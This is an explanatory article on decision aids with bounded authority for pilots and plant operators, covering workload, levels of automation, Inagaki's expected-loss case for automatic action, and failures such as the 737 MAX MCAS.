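# Decision aids with bounded authority for operators under high workload

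## What operators do and why they need help under high workload

A decision aid is a computer system that helps an operator notice, understand, decide or act. The operator is the trained person responsible for a running system, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or someone in the control room of a refinery or power station. The system being run can need more attention than one person can give, and since the 1980s engineers have built aids that do more than sound an alarm. Some check the operator's actions for mistakes. Others propose plans, rearrange displays or take over whole tasks. Designers usually restrict what an aid may do on its own, by task, by time, by the size of the action or by giving the operator a veto. An aid restricted in this way has bounded authority, where authority means the right to make a decision or carry out an action. Authority is distinct from both ability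 and responsibility. An autopilot may be able to land an aircraft without having the right to start the landing, and the captain is responsible for the outcome either way.

### Supervising automatic machinery

Operators today do little of the moment-to-moment control. Under supervisory control, computers hold a temperature, pressure, heading or altitude at its target, while the operator chooses the targets, checks that the automation is meeting them and steps in when it is not. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, sorted a pilot's work into five functions, from controlling the aircraft's attitude to communicating with air traffic control. By that time, automation could perform nearly all the continuous control and most of the separate tasks. Petrochemical plants are also heavily automated, on a larger scale. Cochran, Miller and Bullemer, in *Abnormal Situation Management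 in Petrochemical Plants*, put the number of physical variables to monitor at 1,000 to 10,000, compared with hundreds in a combat aircraft. A plant operator may have seconds or hours to make a critical decision, while a pilot has seconds or minutes.

The work changes abruptly in an upset, a disturbance that the automatic controls cannot correct. Cochran gave two examples in *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I*. In 1989 the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 failed, the crew shut down the right one, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. At least one pilot may have believed that the cockpit's fresh air came from the right engine, and therefore that a smell of smoke indicated a fault on that side. The other pilot did not challenge the assumption, and it persisted despite the instrument readings. In the second example, a level reading at a chemical plant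 had activated the safety interlocks, which block an action while conditions are unsafe, so a batch could not start. The operator disbelieved the reading and overrode the interlock, and the reactor exploded.

Cochran concluded that the people were not really at fault, because the systems had become too complex for individuals to manage reliably. His accounts are too short to settle blame. But in both cases the operators had the relevant reading in front of them and acted on a different understanding of the machine, so more data alone would not have been enough. In the second case, the automation had also blocked the dangerous step, but the operator had the authority to unblock it.

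### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity to meet it, so the same approach and landing can load a tired pilot more than a rested one. Researchers often measure workload with NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task. They rate six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 15, so a rating of 90 for time pressure with a weight of 5 adds 30 points. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.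 Because operators complete both versions after the task, designers cannot use the score to trigger help during an emergency.

Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The British Midland crew, for example, had their engine instruments in view but misinterpreted them.

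Too much work reduces an operator's awareness. Billings wrote that pilots with more information than they can absorb focus on part of it and miss the rest. New equipment often adds to the workload. William Rouse, an engineer writing in the National Research Council's *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems* (1988), described a "technology spiral" in which designers add technology to raise performance, its many modes overwhelm the operators, and the designers respond with more automation, which causes the same problem again. His examples included the radar modes of the F-15 fighter and the flight management system of the Boeing 767.

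Too little work also does harm. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes how fully automating a task leaves the operator with an extra, obligatory monitoring task, of the kind that people do poorly. An aid that removes as much work as possible can therefore take an operator from too much work to too little.

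### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described two problems that arise when designers think operators are unreliable and automate as much as possible. The designers' own errors cause problems, and operators are left with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and often hard, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or stabilising the process by hand after the automatic control has failed.

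Operators who only monitor an automated process get little practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves a process variable to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and sets the process oscillating around the target. Timing and force become less precise without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. The takeover also comes when something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual but has neither. Knowledge of the process also declines, because people recall best what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace.

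Operators also need a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over quickly from automation has no such period and decides on minimal information. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. In one of Billings's accident cases, the automation on a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco was working at its limits, and either the equipment gave no warning or the crew did not notice.

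People who have not been controlling a system are slower to detect that its automation has failed and worse at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1992 report for the Naval Air Warfare Center, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues linked errors in highly automated aircraft to poorer awareness of the system, the workload of monitoring and a weaker ability to return to manual control.

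Bainbridge based her case on other people's studies and on examples, which do not show that automation had made industry or aviation more dangerous overall. Billings had figures that suggested otherwise for aviation. US accident rates had stayed level or fallen during ten years in which highly automated airliners flew with two-person crews. Accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground had dropped sharply after airlines began fitting ground proximity warnings in 1975, which only alert the pilot. But Billings worried about a new class of accident, in which a backup that had been dependable for years had become the main safeguard. Before two takeoff crashes, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the configuration of the aircraft, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work.

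Billings also did not think that designers could avoid the problem by removing the operator. Aircraft fail in ways nobody has planned for, as a United DC-10 did at Sioux City in 1989, and people can reason by analogy when past experience does not cover the case. Bainbridge proposed regular hands-on control or simulator practice, automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and closer collaboration between operator and computer. But she also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

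### The Rouse, Geddes and Curry architecture

In 1987 Rouse, Norman Geddes and Renwick Curry published an outline design for a system to support operators. The system has three main functions, which can be illustrated with the example of a pilot who loses a generator during a descent.

Information management selects and arranges what the operator sees. In the example, it would display the electrical system and hold back routine messages. Error monitoring compares the pilot's actions with what the situation requires and would flag a skipped checklist step or a hand on the wrong switch. Adaptive aiding changes how much the machine does. If the pilot had no time left for the remaining steps, the system might carry out some of them. Rouse's chapter for the National Research Council describes the same functions more generally as filtering and highlighting information, monitoring a plan for errors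 of omission and commission, and performing part or all of the plan when the user lacks the resources.

All three depend on a model of the operator, a running estimate of what the person is doing, has noticed and intends to do, how much more they can take on, and what they are likely to do well or badly. The design combines numerical models with symbolic ones, which represent things such as goals and plans. Sharing one model keeps the functions consistent with each other, but an error in it affects all three. If the model shows the pilot landing when the pilot has decided to climb away, the display will show the wrong page, the error monitor will flag correct actions as errors, and the aiding will help with the wrong task.

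The 1987 paper was a conceptual design and left many difficult issues open. Rouse reviewed earlier support systems and found that most helped people choose among options already identified. Few helped to generate the options, which is usually harder. Few of the concepts reached operational use, and many of those that did met indifference or opposition from the people they were meant to help.

### The Pilot's Associate

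The US military was already building something similar for pilots flying fighters alone. Fighter pilots were receiving more information than they could use in the time they had. The Pilot's Associate was a programme of the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. It was meant to help pilots with a set of linked expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. These would serve as a surrogate crew that assisted the pilot rather than acting in the pilot's place. John Retelle of DARPA and Michael Kaul described the plan at a 1985 workshop, and their account appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986).

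*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes the resulting structure. Two assessors worked out the state of the outside world and the state of the aircraft. Two planners used the results, one to respond to immediate threats and the other to revise the mission. The pilot-vehicle interface connected these four parts to the pilot. Retelle and Kaul had already foreseen the difficulty of deciding which subsystem's message should reach the pilot first. An engine might be on fire while several unidentified radars are tracking the aircraft, a controller has just ordered a change of route and two missiles are approaching, so that every subsystem has an urgent message.

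The associate system had to estimate what the pilot was trying to achieve. It deduced this mainly from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities, using methods that Geddes had published in 1985, according to Miller and Dorneich (2006) in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*. The designers deliberately called it an "associate" rather than an "assistant", "drone" or "coach". An associate covers roughly the same range of work as a human expert and takes the initiative when necessary, though it generally follows the operator's lead. Pilots usually authorised particular behaviours before the mission. The designers gave pilots this authority because pilots are morally responsible for what the aircraft does, and because they were often unwilling to use an associate that they could not control or at least override.

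Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas each led a team with about $40 million, and by 1991 both teams had completed a full mission in simulation. The Army followed with a version for helicopters. Completing a demonstration shows that the parts of a system can run together, but not that pilots fight or fly better with it. In the 1990s a consortium led by Honeywell began applying the idea to petrochemical plants with an associate called AEGIS. The rule that the pilot is in charge had no simple equivalent there. Cochran and colleagues expected the system's autonomy to vary with the situation, the policy of the company and the supervisor, and the operator's preferences.

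### Billings's principles and the current assistants

For aircraft, Billings tried to say what being in charge requires. His premise was that the human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and that US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match. The rest follows from it:

- The human operator must be in command.
- To command effectively the operator must be involved, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that do.
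- To be involved the operator must be informed, through a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the operation.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and at unpredictable times.
- Automation must therefore be predictable. An operator can spot a departure from normal behaviour only by knowing what normal behaviour is.
- Automation must also monitor the operator, since people fail too.
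- Each side must have information about the other's intentions, because nobody can judge an action without knowing its purpose.

These conclusions come from someone with 35 years in aviation safety, who offered them for debate. The requirement to monitor is the most debatable. Bainbridge had concluded that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. She proposed instead that the computer decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. This does not work for failures that develop within seconds, as can happen in a pressurised water reactor, and she accepted that only a reliable automatic response can handle these. In such cases, command can only mean that someone authorised the response beforehand.

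Designers of the newest flight deck assistants are running into the same difficulties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants assistants to collaborate with pilots, not replace them, and expects the systems to progress from giving advice to taking the initiative. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested a prototype with four professional pilots in a simulator. Each was flying alone, as if the other pilot were incapacitated, when an engine's oil temperature rose too high. The assistant worked through the shutdown checklist, with a countdown before each action so that the pilot could stop it. Watching it took up attention that the pilots wanted for flying, much as in Ephrath's experiment, and one complained of having to pick up "half a drill" where the system left off. The assistant also failed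 to set the remaining engine to maximum continuous thrust before the shutdown, and the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. Interviews with four people can reveal faults like these but cannot show whether such a system lowers workload on average. For the US Army, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, addressed the related matters of how pilot and automation hand over tasks and how much the automation shows of what it is doing. Control rooms add a complication that Cochran and colleagues faced with AEGIS. Because 5 to 15 people may be using the assistant at once, an operator who takes over a partly finished procedure may have to ask which colleague or machine did the earlier steps.

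## Bounded authority: what an aid may do without asking

The shutdown assistant that Saunders and colleagues tested carried out each checklist step after a countdown unless the pilot stopped it. Its designers could have given it less authority by making it wait for the pilot's agreement, or more by letting it act at once and report afterwards, without changing its abilities.

### Authority, autonomy and responsibility

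People often call a machine with authority "autonomous", a word that covers two properties. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A planetary rover that steers around rocks but drives only where its controllers send it is fairly self-sufficient and hardly self-directed. It is more dangerous for a machine to have more freedom than capability, as when an aid may move an aircraft's controls on the evidence of one unreliable sensor.

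The operator usually remains responsible however much authority the machine has, which is fair only if the operator could have changed the outcome. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it hides whether the person can change the outcome. They distinguish an information loop, in which a person learns what is happening, from a control loop, in which the person's actions change it. An operator who only gets a message after every automatic action is in the information loop only. They ask what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Their paper is a conceptual argument about AI decision systems in general, but its questions suit a cockpit or control room.

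A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopts Billings's principle that the operator must be in command. That principle does not settle how much control a person has with one second to intervene.

### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and manipulators. Their work led to a scale of ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*. The examples describe an imaginary aid for a refinery operator whose reactor is overheating.

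| Level | What the computer does | The refinery aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the temperature and works out a response |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows every response, from adding coolant to a full shutdown |
| 3 | Narrows the list | It shows two: add coolant or cut the feed |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends cutting the feed by 10% |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | It cuts the feed when the operator presses "accept" |
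| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes in time | It cuts the feed after 30 seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It cuts the feed at once and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | It cuts the feed, and the operator can look this up in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if the computer's own rules call for it | It cuts the feed, and displays a message only about large cuts |
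| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | It cuts the feed, and the operator has no say |

From level 6 upwards, the computer can act without the operator's consent. Inagaki therefore counts the operator as the final authority only up to level 5, and treats level 6 and above as a violation of Billings's principle of human-centred automation. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a 30-second veto preserves most of the operator's authority if the operator is watching the reactor, but none of it if the operator is dealing with a fire elsewhere. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards, so the scale combines the right to act with the duty to report.

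Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with another limitation. The original scale is mainly about choosing and carrying out actions, although a machine can also do much of the work that comes before. They divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

- **Gathering information.** The refinery aid collects readings from twelve thermometers and discards those from one that has failed.
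- **Analysing it.** The aid predicts that the reactor will pass its temperature limit in eight minutes.
- **Choosing an action.** The aid selects a 10% cut in the feed.
- **Carrying it out.** The aid moves the valve.

The refinery might automate the gathering and analysis almost completely, keep the choice at level 4 and let the aid move the valve by itself once the operator has agreed. Inagaki recounts that a US National Research Council committee, after much debate, recommended a similar arrangement for future air traffic control, with high automation for gathering and analysis. Controllers would make the decisions, except where they had certain decision aids then in development, and pilots would carry them out, largely through autopilots. Much engineering research also stops before the system acts. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making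 in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of digital twins, which are computer models of a real machine or plant, updated with sensor data. Fewer than 10% of the studies reviewed demonstrated any feedback from the model to the physical system.

An aid that only handles information can have considerable authority. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during takeoff. The warning system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer try to stop on the runway. The designers set this delay in advance, and the pilots do not consent to it at the time.

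### Whether levels help a designer

A level describes a design once someone has chosen it, but some researchers, including Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, think levels are a poor guide to choosing one. They think people and machines depend on each other within a task, so a designer who only divides up the task will overlook the support each needs from the other.

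Their alternative, coactive design, starts with those dependencies. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the knowledge and abilities each step needs. For each item, the designer rates how well each party could manage alone and whether the other could help. The results become requirements for an interface that lets each party observe, predict and influence what the other does. In the refinery, the aid may calculate the right cut reliably but have no record that a maintenance crew has just isolated a cooling pump. The operator knows this, so the design needs a way to tell the aid. Setting the aid at level 5 would not have revealed that need, and the operator might have approved a calculation that left out the pump.

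Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe two groups of practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines had defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, but found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in many ways. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. For their own design work on highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to know whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represents them all, and whether one operator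 or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop a widely used set of levels of automation, defends a narrower use for them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) assigns levels to the concept phase of a project, when designers are identifying which divisions of work are feasible and what each might lead to. He reserves coactive design for the later phases of detailed design and prototype testing, because it needs data about what each party can do and how the work will flow. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model of stages and levels and elaborating others can address some of the concerns about its use in design.

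The two sides are closer than they seem. Jamieson and Skraaning write that the abstraction may not last beyond conceptual design, and that is roughly the stage where Kaber wants to use it. They still disagree about whether levels predict how well people will perform, a question that depends on experiments with failing automation. In the stories from airlines and drilling, experienced people found the scheme awkward, but nobody compared designs made with levels against designs made without them.

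### Ways to limit authority

Two aids at the same level can have very different authority. At level 7, one might close a valve by 1% and another might shut down the whole refinery. Designers therefore need other limits as well. The table applies six of them to the imaginary refinery aid.

| What the designer limits | Example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The aid may cut the feed but not vent the reactor | A cut can disturb equipment that another operator runs |
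| Size of action | Each cut may be at most 10% | Small cuts add up |
| Number of repetitions | After two cuts in an hour, the aid needs approval | A real emergency may need a third cut at once |
| Time for a veto | The operator has 30 seconds to cancel | The operator may be busy or may not understand the message in time |
| Triggering conditions | Two of three thermometers must show overheating | The thermometers may share a fault |
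| Reversibility | The aid may take only actions that the operator can undo | Reopening the valve does not rescue a spoiled product |

An aid that may act without asking needs limits on both the size of each action and the number of repetitions. If each cut removes 10% of the current feed, two cuts leave 81% of the original flow, which most operators could accept. Ten cuts leave 35%, even though each one stays within the 10% limit.

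Operators can also set some of the limits themselves, before the pressure starts. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for a two-pilot attack and scout helicopter, worked in this way. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, gives the example of a spot report, a message about an enemy the crew has just come across. Before the mission, the crew might approve three ways of handling it:

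- The copilot prepares and sends the report.
- The automation does the work, and the copilot gives final approval.
- The automation sends the report without approval.

These correspond roughly to level 1, level 5, and level 7 or above. During the flight, the software considered only the arrangements that the crew had approved. It scored the possible cockpit configurations by estimating the workload each would create and counting departures from what the pilots expected or preferred. If the copilot was busy selecting a weapon, an automatic report might score better.

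The crew therefore decided which options went on the list, and the software chose among them. A pilot could tell the software to strongly prefer one arrangement, but a large enough saving in workload could outweigh that preference, so a crew that never wanted an automatic report had to leave that option off the list. This division of authority also depends on how well the crew can foresee the mission. Suppose they approve automatic reports at base, then meet an enemy who could locate the helicopter from its radio transmissions. The software is still allowed to send reports, even though the crew's reason for approving them no longer holds. A triggering condition, such as no automatic transmissions within a certain distance of a known threat, would cover this case if somebody had thought to include it.

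Miller accepted that designers might sometimes have to sacrifice operators' autonomy for a faster reaction, given the number of threats a helicopter crew may face.

### Inagaki's argument for acting without consent

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argued that always leaving the final decision to a person can be a mistake. He built on Rouse's observation that people need an aid most when they have the least capacity to deal with it. Someone with time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably have done the task with little help.

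His main example is a warning of engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Below V1 the crew should stop. At or above V1 they should take off and then make an emergency landing. The argument has five premises, the last of them implicit in his method:

1. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the warning, analyse the situation, decide and begin closing the throttles.
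2. The warning may be false.
3. The pilot may misunderstand the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.
4. A wrong or late decision has a cost, which varies with the situation.
5. Authority should go to whichever party has the lower expected loss, meaning the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.

Inagaki calculated the expected losses given that a warning had sounded, and proved that under these assumptions neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those two cases, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

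Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of warnings are genuine and that the aircraft is just below V1. In 10% of genuine cases the pilot brakes too late and runs off the end of the runway, a loss of 100 units. Leaving the decision to the pilot then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. A computer that always stops in time avoids this loss, but it also stops for the 10% of warnings that are false. If an unnecessary stop at high speed means a loss of 20 units, from damaged tyres and some risk to the passengers, the computer's expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the computer should decide.

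At a much lower speed, the pilot has plenty of runway left. Suppose a damaging delay now happens in only 1% of genuine cases and causes a loss of 5 units, while a needless stop causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045 if the pilot decides and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if the computer does, so the pilot should decide.

The result depends on how often the sensor's warnings are genuine. If only half the warnings near V1 were genuine, the pilot's expected loss would be 5 and the computer's 10, and the decision should go back to the pilot. With these losses, the computer does better only when more than two-thirds of warnings are genuine. The example also assumes, optimistically, that pilots never stop for a false warning and that the computer always stops in time.

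In experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as switching authority between pilot and computer did. This finding bears on the objection that designers should fix the display before they take the decision away from the pilot. The words "engine failure" mean "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and the pilot has to interpret them under pressure, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" as well.

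A harder objection is that someone has to supply the probabilities and losses. Nobody can measure precisely how often pilots hesitate after an engine failure at a speed where such failures are rare, and pilots may behave differently if they know the computer will step in. A designer would also have to decide what to minimise before calculating anything. Inagaki and his colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a broken steam generator tube in a pressurised water reactor, with automation at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the steps, but level 7 gave the lowest mental workload.

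Inagaki's reasoning is easiest to accept when a false trigger does almost no harm. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground proximity warning with maximum thrust but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so automatic retraction would seldom go against the pilot's wishes.

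### Five systems in use

Collision avoidance advisories leave the action to the pilot. Airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which issues advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki places TCAS at level 4 because it is not connected to the flight controls and pilots may disregard an advisory if they are certain it is wrong.

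That freedom is risky because the equipment on the two aircraft coordinates its advice, sending one up and the other down. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The crew of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft followed their TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The pilot still moves the controls but has less discretion than level 4 suggests. Airbus also offers an autopilot mode that flies the advisory unless the pilot disconnects it.

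Automatic ground collision avoidance on combat aircraft fits Inagaki's premises better than any airliner system does, since a fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn and be unable to consent. In the version he describes, the computer predicts a collision with the ground and warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so aggressively, the computer does not intervene. Otherwise it takes control and flies the recovery, which Inagaki classes as level 6. The US Air Force began fielding such a system on the F-16 in 2014, and it has since saved more than ten pilots. It acts at almost the last moment when recovery is possible, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. It takes full control for only seconds, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up before returning control to the pilot.

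Emergency autoland has authority for much longer. Garmin's system, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for light aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

The system's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the aircraft's operator, the system started automatically when the cabin pressure became unsafe. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they left the system on because of the weather, the mountains and the uncertain state of the aircraft. It landed them safely near Denver. Its automatic radio messages had wrongly reported an incapacitated pilot,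 since low cabin pressure is only an indirect sign of incapacity. The mistake did little harm. A conscious pilot can cancel this kind of activation if it is mistaken, and if the pilots really are incapacitated, nobody on board could fly the aircraft better than the system.

In nuclear plants, an automatic system can shut down the reactor without the operator's approval. This shutdown, called a trip, typically happens when at least two of four independent channels show that a measurement such as pressure or power has crossed a limit. In a pressurised water reactor, the control rods then drop into the core within a few seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor themselves, but they cannot stop the rods once they start to drop. In Cochran's chemical plant example, by contrast, the operator could override the interlock.

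One-sided authority makes sense when stopping is the safe direction and the main consequence of a false trip is lost electricity generation. Whether stopping is safe depends on the reactor's physics. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the control rods briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core because of the rods' design, and the emergency shutdown contributed to the final power surge. Even when a trip works, the response must continue, because the fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators misjudged how much water was in the system and cut back the flow.

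The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a limit on each action can fail when the action can repeat. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the main wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a full nose-down range of slightly less than 5 degrees. After a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing had not limited the number of activations, so two with little correction in between could use up nearly the whole range.

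On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept correcting it. After the first officer took over, the corrections became too small and the aircraft dived into the sea. The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 brought the total number of deaths to 346.

The pilots had a form of veto, since two switches would cut power to the stabiliser motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor was also setting off several other warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. In the terms of Inagaki's calculation, Boeing had underestimated both the chance of a false trigger, which depended on a single sensor, and the harm, which grew each time MCAS activated again. The redesigned version compares two sensors and does not activate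 if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column.

### EASA's AI levels

MCAS had far more authority than many systems that contain AI, although it used simple, fixed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, is developing a separate scheme for aviation systems that do use AI. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, it describes four broad levels according to the relationship between the system and its human user. Level 0 provides information without taking part in decisions. EASA's 2024 guidance divides each of the other levels in two:

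| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically on decisions that the user directs (cooperation) | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision (collaboration) | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user if a person is needed | Limited |
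| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B) differ mainly in who may change the plan. At 2A, the system works towards the user's goal under a division of tasks set in advance. At 2B, the person and the system share a goal and can redistribute tasks as the situation develops. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate would be hard to place because its crew approved the possible divisions beforehand, as at 2A, but the software chose between them in flight, which is closer to 2B.

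EASA's levels combine Sheridan and Verplank's concern with who decides and the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Level 1A covers gathering and analysing information, 1B covers choosing, and action begins at 2A. The levels do not limit the size of an action or how often the system may repeat it, so designers have to set those limits for each system. EASA also writes that putting a person in the loop is not enough, which is similar to Wilson and colleagues' complaint.

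EASA is still developing the rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements on levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA has released for comment a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which explores operations in which the user is remote or absent. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards requirements for individual domains, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

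## Whether more authority makes failures worse

EASA's levels describe how much a machine does and how much say the user keeps, but do not predict how people will cope when the machine fails. Most of the evidence on that comes from experiments that vary the degree of automation, which rises when an aid works at a higher level within one stage of the work or takes on a later stage as well. A refinery aid that predicts overheating has a lower degree than one that also recommends a cut in the feed, and the degree rises again if the aid makes the cut itself. The measure only puts designs in order, and it cannot rank an aid that does all the analysis but recommends nothing against one that does little analysis but suggests an action.

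A higher degree of automation often brings more authority, but not always. An aid that recommends a cut has a higher degree of automation than one that displays a prediction, but no more authority to act. The measure also leaves out limits on the size of an action. Experiments on the degree of automation therefore provide only indirect evidence about authority.

### The routine-failure trade-off

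The routine-failure trade-off is the claim that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. It consists of four predictions. As the degree of automation rises:

- **Routine performance** improves.
- **Performance under failure** gets worse.
- **Workload** falls while the automation is working.
- **Situation awareness** falls.

The fourth prediction is meant to explain the second, through the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of an aid that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them worse off when it makes an error.

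### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested different ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which either the person or the computer could monitor the displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. The experimenters made the automation fail several times to see how well people recovered.

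Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The results for automated action fit the trade-off, but the rise in awareness with automated selection contradicts it. The effects depended as much on which part of the job the computer took over as on how much it took over.

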